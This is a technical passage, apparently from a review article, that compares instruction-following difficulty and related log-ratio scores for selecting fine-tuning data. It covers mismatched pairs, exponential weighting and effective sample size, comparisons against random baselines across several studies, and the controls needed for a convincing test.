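Du and colleagues almost certainly kept either the pairs with the lowest IFD or every pair up to a limit of one. Half the pairs were undamaged before filtering, and filtering raised that share to 70.0 percent with IFD and 93.5 percent with the alignment score. Swapping a response moves its IFD toward one or above, so keeping the highest ratios without a limit would have pushed the undamaged share below half. A limit that removed 57 percent of the swapped pairs and no undamaged ones would produce the 70 percent share.

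The scoring models also differed. For IFD, the model was first trained for 20 rounds on the target dataset. That dataset may have included the swapped responses, in which case the training would have made them look less unusual. The comparison between 0.714 and 0.725 is therefore poor evidence of whether weak or strong dependence makes better training data.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful because it compares high and low values of the same score. The results for the full data match those for the original collections, so these pairs apparently contained no swaps. Mol-Instructions is a set of molecular biology questions, with answers scored by their similarity to a reference answer.

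| Collection | Average prompt length | Average response length | Weak dependence | Strong dependence | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 471 | 71 | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.750 |
| AQUA-RAT | 77 | 106 | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.299 |
| Mol-Instructions | 111 | 108 | 0.800 | 0.822 | 0.812 |
| FiQA | 42 | 256 | 0.373 | 0.781 | – |

Strong dependence did better in all four collections, though only slightly on PubMedQA. Deliberate corruption can't fully explain why Du and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues.

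### What weak and strong dependence can mean

The same score can have several causes, which call for different decisions. Li and colleagues report the two losses for some of their pairs.

| Prompt | Response | Loss without prompt | Loss with prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the coronavirus briefly | A paragraph on the virus and its symptoms | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 |
| Write a poem about struggling with an unseen force | A poem | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 |
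| Summarize a conversation about car maintenance | A summary that repeats much of the input | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 |
| Name the emotion in a tweet by someone frustrated | "Frustration" | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 |
| Give a famous quote from *Pride and Prejudice* | The novel's opening sentence | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 |

The paper lists the poem's IFD as 0.928, which doesn't follow from its losses.

Weak dependence can mean that the response belongs to another prompt. It can also mean that the task is hard, and the prompt contains what a good reader would need but the scoring model can't yet use it. Or the task may be open-ended, like the poem, where thousands of different responses would be equally suitable. Li and colleagues interpret the coronavirus example as a failure to follow the instruction. A simpler explanation is that the response names its subject in the first word, and the model can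 predict the rest of a familiar description from there.

Strong dependence can come from a specific, correct answer to a demanding question, which is what Du and colleagues hope to find. It can also come from an easy task. The model had evidently memorized the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and with a loss of 0.026 it had almost nothing left to learn from the pair. The car-maintenance summary scores well for a third reason, which is that much of it repeats the prompt.

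Li and colleagues' description of high-IFD data fits a mixture of hard and open-ended tasks. Besides the story prompts mentioned earlier, the data includes many requests to generate a list or explain a concept. ChatGPT rated high-IFD prompts above low-IFD prompts on complexity, depth and required knowledge, but lower on clarity. Lower clarity may simply come with complexity, or some prompts may have been too vague to determine a response.

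### How both policies can succeed

The share of mismatched pairs in a collection strongly affects the mix of pairs that show weak dependence. As an invented example, suppose that 4 percent of well-matched pairs and 40 percent of mismatched pairs have an IFD between 0.95 and 1, and that the remaining mismatched pairs have an IFD above 1.

| Mismatched pairs in the whole collection | Mismatched pairs among those with IFD from 0.95 to 1 |
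|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 91% |

Filtering for high IFD selects mostly hard and open-ended tasks when 1 percent of the pairs are mismatched, but it would select mostly wrong answers if half were mismatched, as in FedDQC.

The tests differed too. Du and colleagues mostly trained and tested on the same narrow task, where the prompt determines the correct answer. In PubMedQA, for example, a medical question comes with text from the study it is about, so a response that hardly depends on this text is probably poor. Li and colleagues had people and other models judge replies to a wide range of prompts, where practice at stories and explanations would help. Their model's weaker results in mathematics are consistent with this explanation. The FiQA results fit it less well, because keeping responses that depend strongly on the prompt had its largest advantage there, even though FiQA's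 prompts are short and its responses long and open, much as in Alpaca.

The two rules can select the same pair if one score is summed over tokens and the other isn't. Suppose a 300-token response has a per-token loss of 1.2 without its prompt and 1.1 with it, and an 8-token response has losses of 3.0 and 0.5. The long response has both the higher IFD (0.92 against 0.17) and the higher summed difference (30 nats against 20). Du and colleagues' formula does sum over tokens, but the cutoffs they tried on PubMedQA ran only from 0 to 1.2, which would be tiny for a sum over a 71-token response. Their code therefore probably averaged, in which case the two rules do disagree.

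Researchers have also tried to explain the value of data by the gradient it produces, the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.49 between the alignment score and gradient size, and took small gradients as a sign that strongly dependent pairs are easy to learn. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead found smaller gradients for weakly dependent pairs, which have high IFD. They compared the 200 WizardLM pairs with the highest IFD to the 200 with the lowest. In one set of the model's weights, the gradient size was 1.3 for high IFD and 6.1 for low IFD. The high-IFD gradients were also spread over more independent directions, with an effective number of 88.5 against 14.2.

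Length may explain much of the second result. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so a pair with few tokens can't spread its gradient over many directions. Averaging over the tokens of a longer response also tends to make the gradient smaller. If low-IFD responses in WizardLM are short, as they are in Alpaca, both differences would appear even if the pairs were equally useful. Whether or not length is the cause, small gradients can't identify good data when the two camps find them at opposite ends of the score range.

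### One as a boundary

In their work on chip-design code, Shen and colleagues call the usual IFD cutoff of one a natural boundary that needs no tuning, because IFD is below one exactly when the prompt lowers the loss on the response.

The reasoning would be sound if L(y) came from the true marginal likelihood, because a ratio of one would then mean a PMI of zero. Estimating L(y) with an empty prompt shifts that boundary by a different amount for each response. Suppose a 200-token response has a PMI of −10 nats with the wrong prompt, and the empty-prompt estimate of its log marginal likelihood is 25 nats too low. The computed difference is then +15 nats, or 0.075 per token. If the loss is 1.5 without the prompt, it is 1.425 with the prompt, and IFD is 0.95. The mismatched pair would pass the filter and rank near the top as a valuable hard example.

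Practice pairs also move the boundary because they teach the scoring model to use prompts, which should lower L(y|x) by more than L(y) for many pairs and bring their ratios below one. Li and colleagues gave their model one pass over 1,000 pairs, while Shen and colleagues gave theirs three. Even with the threshold fixed at one, such choices affect which pairs fall below it, so changing them is in effect a way of tuning the threshold.

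Shen and colleagues did not change or remove the threshold in any of their ablations. In one ablation, removing the practice stage lowered average success rates by 1.9 to 3.0 percentage points on three benchmarks. The scoring model also supplies the representations used for clustering, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from IFD.

The rule has another weakness that even a perfectly placed boundary would not fix. It ranks a pair with an IFD of 0.999 among the best in the collection but discards a pair with 1.001, so it favors pairs in the range where a small estimation error does the most harm. It is safer to set the cutoff using pairs with randomly swapped prompts. If 95 percent of the swapped pairs score above 0.94, for example, one can discard everything above 0.94 and prefer high scores among the rest. This cutoff will also remove some good open-ended pairs, so it helps to read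 a sample of what it discards.

### A filter for visual data

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, arrived at a rule much like IFD's for models that answer questions about images. They don't compute the likelihood of the response. Instead, they show a model an image and an answer, ask whether the answer is valid, and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They do this with and without the question in view:

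yes shift = log P(yes | image, question, answer) − log P(yes | image, answer)

The "no" shift is defined the same way. They keep a pair only if the question raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "no". This filter kept 59 percent of the Vision-Flan collection and 64 percent of The Cauldron. From the remaining pairs, they select those with the smallest "yes" shift.

One experiment compared high and low scores by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on different subsets of Vision-Flan. Performance is scaled so that 100 matches training on the full dataset.

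| Selected pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest positive yes shift | 103.5 with 10 percent of the data, 104.8 with 15 percent |
| Largest yes shift | Below random selection at both sizes |
| Largest no shift | Worst of all, and below random selection at every size tried |

The pattern supports first removing conflicting pairs and then favoring pairs with weak dependence. On The Cauldron, where templates produced many near-duplicates, some methods that select for variety did slightly better than this rule when they kept 30 percent or more of the data.

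Sun and colleagues say that a large shift indicates an easy question that the model can answer from language habits alone, while a small one indicates a pair near the model's decision boundary. The formula doesn't guarantee either. If the probability of "yes" is 0.80 without the question and 0.95 with it, the shift is only 0.17, although the model is confident in both cases. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.30, the shift is 1.79, although the model still rates the answer as more likely wrong than right. The smallest positive shifts may come mostly from answers that plausibly describe the image even without a question. These could be good training data, but for a different reason. The paper also starts from the premise that in good data the question should change the verdict substantially, which is hard to reconcile with choosing the pairs where it changes least.

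### What a model learns from responses alone

If a response hardly depends on its prompt, one might expect a model to learn little from the pair about following instructions. The identity behind the log-ratio suggests otherwise:

log p(y|x) = log p(y) + log-ratio

SFT raises the conditional likelihood of the training responses. It can do this by making such responses more probable in general or by tying them more closely to their prompts. When responses depend only weakly on their prompts, the model mainly learns to make them more probable in general. Experiments that remove the prompts altogether show how much this kind of learning can achieve.

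Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained base models on the 1,030 responses in LIMA, a small hand-picked dataset, replacing every prompt with an empty string. They then compared these models with ones trained on the full prompt-response pairs, using a length-adjusted win rate on which equally good models would score 50 percent.

| Model | Before training | After training on responses alone |
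|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Hewitt and colleagues estimated that just under 10 percent of LIMA responses begin by restating the prompt, which would put the missing prompt back. After they removed most of these restatements, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3 percent.

Their explanation is that base models already give a response that fits the prompt a higher probability than one that doesn't, but that both probabilities are very low. To test this, they measured how often a model gave a prompt's own response in Alpaca a higher likelihood than a response to another prompt. The base Llama model did so 80.4 percent of the time, and the version trained on full prompt-response pairs did so 77.4 percent of the time. This comparison uses conditional likelihood, which also depends on the length and rarity of the two responses, so the percentages probably understate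 how well the models match prompts to responses.

Training could improve a model's answers to general prompts even when the training responses did not resemble the ones it would later need. Llama models trained to write poems from titles won 22.9 percent of comparisons on general prompts, and those trained on mathematics problems won 23.7 percent. Training on chess games did not help, and the win rate was 2.1 percent.

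An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that models trained without prompts met fewer of a prompt's separate requirements, such as the number of items in a list or the position of keywords. Llama-3.1-8B met 77 percent of them after training on Alpaca's full pairs and 69 percent after training on its responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79 and 74 percent. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 51.0 percent after training with prompts and 43.6 percent after training without them. Prompts seem to be most useful for teaching a model to attend to details.

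An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the responses, each with an explanation of the safety rule behind it. Models trained without any prompts learned to give these refusals to unsafe requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on full prompt-response pairs. The explanation indicates what kind of request the refusal answers, so the model can learn when to use it. Prompts may matter much more for a standard refusal that gives no reason.

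Kung and Peng (2023) found something similar in earlier work on classification, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They removed everything from the task descriptions except the possible outputs, or supplied examples with wrong answers, and the resulting models did about as well as those trained on the originals. With little training data, random guessing scored 42.6 percent, compared with 43 percent for instruction tuning and about 30 percent for the untuned model. Most of the benefit in that setting could have come from learning which answers were allowed.

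These findings help explain why selecting for weak dependence can work. If the base model already connects prompts to responses, a few thousand long, varied responses may be enough to teach it how to reply. Mismatched pairs can still do harm, because a response paired with the wrong prompt is evidence that prompts are irrelevant, which LIMA's good answers with hidden prompts were not. In FedDQC, mismatching half the pairs lowered PubMedQA accuracy from 0.750 to 0.681.

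### Choosing an end for a particular dataset

A random sample of about 100 pairs, read by hand, gives a rough estimate of how many are mismatched. If the share is more than a few percent, removing pairs with weak dependence should come first. If nearly every pair fits, the choice depends on what the model is for. Keeping pairs with strong dependence makes sense when prompts determine their answers, as in mathematics or questions about a document. For general conversation, it is more reasonable to keep pairs with weak dependence, once the worst pairs are gone.

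It also helps to find out why the pairs at the chosen end of the range score as they do. Scoring them with a larger model and having a person read them can separate the main causes of weak dependence, though not perfectly.

| Cause of weak dependence | Score under a larger model | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | Still weak | The response doesn't fit |
| Hard task | Stronger | The response fits |
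| Open-ended task | Still weak | The response fits |

When a response depends strongly on its prompt, the loss with the prompt is informative by itself. If that loss is close to zero, as for the quote from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model has little left to learn. Copied responses still need the earlier check for shared wording, because their loss can stay well above zero, as it did for the car-maintenance summary.

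If the budget allows, one can train a small model on the highest-scoring examples, another on the lowest-scoring, and a third on a random sample with the same number of response tokens. The test prompts should resemble the intended use, because the gap between models can depend on the test. Li and colleagues' low-IFD model lost 87 of 100 human comparisons with the high-IFD model but trailed it by only 1.3 points on the benchmarks.

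## Turning scores into weights and comparing them with random selection

Someone who has decided whether to favor high or low scores still has to turn each score into a weight, which multiplies the example's loss during training. The function used for this determines whether the model learns from most of the data or from a handful of examples. The trained model then has to outperform one trained on a random sample, which takes almost no effort to draw.

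### From score to weight

A hard cutoff gives every example a weight of one or zero. The cutoff can be a fixed score, a fixed share of the data, or both. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses both, discarding pairs with an IFD of one or more and keeping the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million pairs. An absurdly high score does limited damage under a cutoff, because all the pairs that pass count equally. Jain and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which fills half the budget with the highest-scoring examples and the other half with a random draw.

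The exponential weight that Kadasi and colleagues use, exp(λ × score), has a simple meaning when the score is a summed log-ratio:

exp(λ × log [p(y|x) / p(y)]) = [p(y|x) / p(y)]^λ

With λ = 1, the weight is the ratio of conditional to marginal likelihood itself, so an example that scores 10 nats higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much. A smaller λ reduces this factor, but summed scores often differ by tens of nats, so even λ = 0.1 can let one example outweigh hundreds of others.

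The effective sample size measures this concentration:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and it approaches one when a single example has nearly all the weight. Suppose three examples have scores of 5, 20 and 60.

| Function | Weight at 5 | Weight at 20 | Weight at 60 | Effective sample size |
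|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| exp(0.1 × score) | 1.6 | 7.4 | 403 | 1.04 |
| exp(0.1 × score), at most 10 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 10 | 2.30 |
| exp(0.01 × score) | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.57 |

With λ = 0.1, the third example gets 98 percent of the total weight, so the model learns almost nothing from the other two. The third example's score may be due only to its length.

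For a large dataset whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective share of the data is about exp(−λ²s²). With λ = 0.1, this is 37 percent if s is 10 nats and 11 percent if s is 15. An effective share of one half requires a λ of about 0.83 / s. Real scores often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so it is safer to compute the effective sample size from the actual weights before training.

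The earlier comparison of summed and per-token weights showed that the right λ depends on the units of the score, so anyone who switches between the two forms has to choose λ again.

Clipping sets a maximum weight. With λ = 0.1 and a maximum of 10, every score above 23 gets the same weight. This also limits the effect of estimation errors. In the earlier example, leaving out one alternative prompt raised a pair's score from 11.4 to 31.1. With clipping, the pair's weight would rise about threefold instead of sevenfold. But if many examples reach the maximum, they all get equal weight, and the function behaves much like a cutoff.

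Normalization divides every weight by the average weight. It changes neither the shares nor the effective sample size, but it keeps the overall size of the loss the same as in unweighted training. The exponential weights in the table average 137. With plain gradient descent, leaving them unnormalized would have the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 137. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, mostly cancels this constant factor.

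Normalizing once over the whole dataset is better than normalizing within each batch, the small group of examples that the model processes in one training step. Within a batch, an example's weight depends on which other examples happen to be there. The example that scored 20 would get 82 percent of the weight in a batch with the example that scored 5, but 2 percent in a batch with the example that scored 60.

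Length can also affect a response's effective weight through the loss. Many training programs average the loss over all the response tokens in a batch, so a 400-token response counts 20 times as much as a 20-token one even if both have a weight of one. The weights apply to whole examples only if the program first averages the loss within each response.

A filter and a set of weights can have the same effective sample size but require different amounts of training compute. A filter that keeps 5 percent of 50,000 examples leaves 2,500 to train on. Weights with an effective sample size of 2,500 still require a pass over all 50,000, unless one drops the examples with weights close to zero.

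### The Task-Specificity Score experiments

Kadasi and colleagues tested both filtering and weighting. They used three small models: Gemma and Llama models with about 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. They fine-tuned each model separately on Alpaca, Dolly (about 15,000 pairs written by Databricks employees) and NI-20 (20 types of task from Natural Instructions), then added up its scores on ARC Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

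They compared random selection with six other strategies. One filtered the data by perplexity and another by IFD. The other four used either the Task-Specificity Score (TSS), their averaged-prompt score, or TSS++, the variant with hard alternatives described earlier. TSS++ also adds a multiple of the response's conditional log-likelihood per token as a measure of quality. They used each score once as a filter and once to compute exponential weights.

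With 5 percent of the data selected, the best strategy beat random selection in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection, and the average gain was 0.703 points. With 15 percent, the paper reports an average gain of 1.253 points, but the nine gains in its table average 1.324.

These averages overstate the benefit because they compare the best of seven strategies, picked after the results were known, with a single random baseline. Random selection was one of the seven, so the gain could never be negative. If all seven were equally good and their results varied only by chance, the best would beat the random baseline by an average of 1.35 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 0.52 points on the sum of four benchmarks would then produce the entire gain at 5 percent, and one of 0.93 points would produce the gain at 15 percent.

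The number of wins supports the method a little more. If the seven strategies were equally good, the four based on task specificity would win about five of nine settings. They won eight at the 5 percent budget and five at the 15 percent budget, so only the smaller budget gives evidence of an advantage over chance. The nine settings are also not independent, since they share models and collections.

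The results also give a rough indication of how much scores vary by chance. Llama scored 138.191 after ordinary training on all of Dolly and 141.979 after training on a perplexity-based selection that kept 100 percent of Dolly. Both runs used the same examples, though perhaps in a different order. The gap of 3.788 points is larger than any of the gains over random selection at 5 or 15 percent.

The largest gain over full-data training came from Llama on Alpaca, with TSS++ weights and a budget of 45 percent. The gain is given as 7.916 points in the text but 3.788 in the table. The text matches the scores (147.304 minus 139.388), while 3.788 is the gap between the two Dolly runs. The same model scored 6.063 points higher than one trained on a random 45 percent of the data, and it improved on all four benchmarks. This is the strongest single result for the method, but it was singled out in the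 paper because the gain was high.

Beating full-data training is weak evidence for a selection method when fine-tuning lowers the model's score. On Dolly, Qwen's best score at any budget was 154.110, slightly below its score of 154.218 before fine-tuning.

Exponential weights based on TSS++ did best in five of the nine settings at 5 percent, while weights based on the original TSS did best in none. One possible reason is that both terms of TSS++ are at most zero, so exp(λ × score) is at most one and no example can get an enormous weight. The original score adds up log probabilities over the whole response and has no such limit.

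It is unclear how much data the weighted runs used. According to the description of the experiment, they trained on the full dataset, which would give them 20 times as many examples as the random baseline at the 5 percent budget. In that case, the budget should not have affected their scores, but on Dolly, Qwen with TSS++ weights scored 153.582 at 5 percent and 154.110 at 15 percent. Either the weighted runs used only part of the data or this difference is also due to chance.

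### Selection from millions of pairs

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested IFD on a much larger pool of 5.8 million pairs, collected from the sources of Tülu 2, an earlier model in the Tulu3 family. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different selections from this pool. For the IFD selection, they used the original form of the score, the ratio of losses, and kept the highest-scoring pairs.

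The comparison uses two random baselines. The unbalanced baseline draws from the whole pool, most of which comes from two sources, FLAN and Open Orca. The balanced one draws equally from every source. The table shows four of the seven benchmarks, but the average covers all seven. SQuAD asks questions about a passage in the prompt, and TyDi QA tests question answering in several languages.

| Selection | Method | GSM8K | TyDi QA | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average |
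|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 200,000 | Random, unbalanced | 17.2 | 52.7 | 83.5 | 18.4 | 40.9 |
| | Random, balanced | 16.6 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 33.2 | 42.2 |
| | IFD | 17.5 | 38.7 | 57.9 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| 10,000 of 5.8 million | Random, unbalanced | 17.4 | 53.2 | 83.6 | 15.1 | 40.7 |
| | Random, balanced | 16.5 | 50.9 | 78.0 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
| | IFD | 13.0 | 40.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| 326,000 of 5.8 million | Random, unbalanced | 18.0 | 55.3 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
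| | Random, balanced | 21.8 | 50.7 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| | IFD | 21.8 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |

IFD had a lower average score than both random baselines in all three settings, even though it beat both on AlpacaEval every time. In the smaller pool, its AlpacaEval score was the highest of any method. Its SQuAD score was the lowest of any method in all three settings, and it fell to 17.0 when the selection grew to 326,000 pairs. Each random result is an average of three runs, each with a new random sample, while each IFD result comes from a single run. Chance could explain the small differences on GSM8K in the smaller pool, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points on SQuAD.

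The following interpretation was not tested by Ivison and colleagues. In SQuAD, the prompt contains the answer. If a passage names the architect of a building and the question asks who designed it, the right response is that name. The name might have a loss of 5 nats per token without the prompt and 0.1 with it, a loss ratio of 0.02. A filter that keeps high IFD scores would discard nearly every pair like this. The model would then train on almost no examples of finding a short answer in a passage, and on many open-ended replies, which AlpacaEval rewards.

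The GSM8K results suggest that it matters whether the prompt contains the answer or only determines it. A mathematics problem determines its answer, but the solution still has to be worked out, and much of its wording does not appear in the problem. When Ivison and colleagues selected from the smaller pool, IFD did about as well as random selection on GSM8K.

A model that finds the answer can also score low on SQuAD if it has learned to reply in full paragraphs, because the metric compares its reply with a short reference answer. This could explain why the score fell further when the model trained on more of the selected data. Checking how often the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply could separate this effect from a failure to find the answer.

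Ivison and colleagues offer an explanation based on data sources. They found that perplexity and IFD each favored one source, either FLAN or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Their wording links IFD with FLAN, but they probably reversed the two names. They say the preference explains IFD's good results on AlpacaEval, where scores improve when a model trains on text from GPT models, and that makes sense only if IFD favored ShareGPT. Their explanation is compatible with the previous one. FLAN contains many short-answer tasks, including SQuAD itself, and IFD may disfavor FLAN because its answers depend so strongly on their prompts.

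The mix of sources has a large effect even without a score. In the smaller pool, balancing the sources raised random selection's AlpacaEval result from 18.4 to 33.2, closing more than half the gap to IFD's 45.9. A study that compares IFD only with an unbalanced random sample could therefore credit IFD with a gain that a simple quota on sources would produce.

IFD did worse with the larger pool. Choosing 10,000 pairs from 200,000 keeps the top 5 percent, while choosing 10,000 from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.17 percent. Estimation errors probably account for a larger share of the most extreme scores, so a stricter cutoff may select for errors as well as for weak dependence.

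Scoring the larger pool also takes a lot of computation. Ivison and colleagues count a training step as three scoring passes, so scoring 5.8 million pairs once takes nearly 100 times as much computation as training twice on 10,000 pairs of average length. IFD needs a second pass without the prompts.

Selection can still work at this scale. Ivison and colleagues' preferred method, RDS+, chooses pairs whose representations inside the model resemble those of sample questions from the target task. It averaged 46.4 with the smaller pool and 50.5 with the larger one. But RDS+ has an advantage over IFD and random selection, which don't use sample questions from the target task.

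### Earlier reversals and the cost of scoring

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) had already cast doubt on selection scores. It tested four strategies on LLaMA-7B, using budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from each of four collections. One strategy kept the examples with the highest IFD scores, and another kept those with the longest responses. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA, which combines ratings from a trained model with a check for near-duplicates, consistently beat random selection.

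On Dolly, IFD was the best strategy with a budget of 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. However, Dolly has only about 15,000 examples, so any two selections of 10,000 must share at least half of their examples, and the strategies can't have differed very much. The comparison also used only 300 test prompts, which gives a win rate near 50 percent a margin of error of up to about 6 points. The reversal may therefore be due to chance rather than the budget. Either way, one test at one budget is a poor guide to choosing a strategy.

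The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst strategy on MMLU, but it was competitive when Diddee and Ippolito averaged results over seven tasks. Results on AlpacaEval were hardly correlated with those on IFEval, which checks whether a response meets explicit requirements such as a minimum length, and at the largest budget the correlation was close to negative.

One of Diddee and Ippolito's baselines suggests that the scores do help identify useful examples. They removed every example that any of the strategies had selected, then drew a random sample from the rest. Models trained on this sample did worse than the others in most of the evaluations. This supports the strategies as a group, but it doesn't show that IFD contributed.

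They also measured the cost of selection on rented hardware.

| Collection | Scoring with IFD | Training on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct (196,000 examples) | $427 | $216 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $188 | $29 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $111 | $16 |
| Dolly (15,000) | $32 | $5 |

By these figures, scoring takes two to seven times as long as the training it is supposed to save, but most of that time seems to be due to slow code. Scoring took 15 minutes per 1,000 examples, or about 67 examples a minute. Training on all of Alpaca took two hours. If it made three passes over the data, as in the paper's standard settings, it processed about 1,300 examples a minute, even though a training step takes more computation than a scoring pass. With efficient code and the same model, the two scoring passes for IFD should take less than a quarter of the computation of three training passes. A smaller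 scoring model would reduce this further, and later training runs can reuse the scores.

### Comparisons from 2026

Several studies from 2026 compare IFD with a random sample of the same size. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected 10,000 examples from each of three collections and averaged five training runs per result. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 10 percent of a mixture of mathematics, code and general prompts, with three runs each. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) selected up to 8,000 examples from separate pools of mathematics, code and science, with one fixed seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The table gives average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a row because the benchmarks differ between studies.

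| Study | Model | Training pool | Random | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.06 | 48.92 |
| | | WizardLM | 48.03 | 50.19 |
| | | CoT | 38.65 | 44.30 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Alpaca-GPT4 | 66.76 | 67.24 |
| | | WizardLM | 64.74 | 64.13 |
| | | CoT | 60.13 | 61.84 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | Mixture | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| | Llama 2 7B | Mixture | 30.1 | 30.0 |
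| Wang and colleagues | Marin 8B | Three pools, 8,000 from each | 46.02 | 44.42 |

Li, Wang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for IFD, which beat random selection in five of their six settings. *Superfiltering*, the small-model version of IFD, beat it in all six, by 0.83 to 5.38 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains, because the two versions agree and each result comes from five runs.

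However, the gains may come from preserving the models' existing abilities rather than teaching new ones. Both models had already been through instruction training, so further training could do damage. The largest gain came from CoT, a collection of worked reasoning. Llama scored 29.38 on code after training on a random sample of CoT, compared with 39.19 after training on the IFD selection. A random sample of Alpaca-GPT4 gave 38.30. Worked reasoning is unlikely to teach a model to write programs, so the IFD selection probably preserved more of Llama's existing ability. This would fit the earlier finding, from another experiment, that pairs with high IFD tended to produce small gradients.

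Wang and colleagues started from a base model, and IFD did worse than random selection in 11 of their 12 comparisons (four budgets in each of three subjects). In mathematics, it trailed by 2.6 points at the smallest budget and by about 3 at the others. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, every IFD selection left the model below the 30.49 it had scored before training. One more correct answer on HumanEval is worth 0.6 points, and the results come from a single seed, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, the direction is consistent, and it agrees with the earlier evidence that favoring answers that depend weakly on their prompts works poorly when the prompts determine the answers.

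That explanation doesn't fit all the results. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, IFD also raised the average score on reasoning tests, which included school mathematics, in five of six settings. The difference between a base model and one that already follows instructions might explain the conflict, but the studies also differ in their data and training settings. Testing this would require changing only the starting model.

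Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested PVI, the version of the log-ratio that uses two fine-tuned copies of a model. They selected the examples with the lowest scores, whose input helped least, and compared this with four other measures of difficulty and with random selection. The tests used three collections of multiple-choice questions, two models, and budgets from 1 to 75 percent. Random selection was consistently competitive with all five measures and often better.

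These experiments may understate how well PVI works. Both copies had trained on the examples they scored, and memorization can distort those scores. The paper's formula also gives the empty input to the copy trained with inputs, and the full input to the copy trained without them. This is probably a misprint, but if the code did the same, the scores would not measure PVI.

Pandia and colleagues think that random selection does well because it represents the whole collection, while selecting by difficulty score draws from a narrow part of it. To measure this, they grouped the examples into clusters and compared each selection's distribution over the clusters with that of the full data. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. But these correlations combine all the budgets. A 75 percent selection will always resemble the full data more than a 1 percent selection,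 and it will usually train a better model for other reasons, so the budget could produce much of the correlation.

Their direct test of the idea is more convincing. They divided the data into as many clusters as the budget allowed and took one random example from each. On the multiple-choice collections, this did about as well as ordinary random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tulu3, which covers many more subjects, it beat random selection on MMLU at all five budgets, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, though its results on code were mixed. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster did not improve results further. Someone who wants to use a log-ratio could test it the same way, choosing within clusters once by score and once at random.

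Han and Huang report that models trained on the 10 percent of the data selected by IFD scored between 1.186 and 1.294 against full-data training, where 1 means as many wins as losses. Their main tables have no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of this lead comes from the score and how much from using less data. Using less data can help even without a score. In experiments with Qwen2.5 by Li, Wang and colleagues, training on 10,000 random examples beat training on the full data for all three collections.

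### Controls for a convincing test

Testing the score takes several training runs for each method. Every run of the random baseline should draw a new sample, as Ivison and colleagues did, because samples differ in quality. A score always selects the same examples from the same pool, so repeating only the training would miss some of the variation. To capture more of it, one can draw a random half of the pool for each run and apply every method to that half. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, each method needs eight runs for a 1-point difference between two methods to equal two standard errors.

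The test should also include more than one model, because a result from one model is weak evidence about how the same data will affect another. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another. Relationships between benchmarks were much more stable across models.

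If the pool combines several sources, the comparison should include a second random baseline that matches the mix of sources the score selected. If this baseline does as well as the score, a quota for each source would give the same result with less computation. If the pool has no separate sources, clusters of similar prompts can serve as the groups.

A baseline that keeps the longest responses takes almost no computation, and it came within 0.12 points of IFD in the experiments by Fu and colleagues described earlier. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include this baseline. A stricter version replaces each selected example with a random one of about the same length. If the examples selected by score still give better results, length can't be the reason. When a model judges the responses, a length-adjusted win rate like the one Diddee and Ippolito used is also necessary,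 because such judges tend to rate long answers higher.

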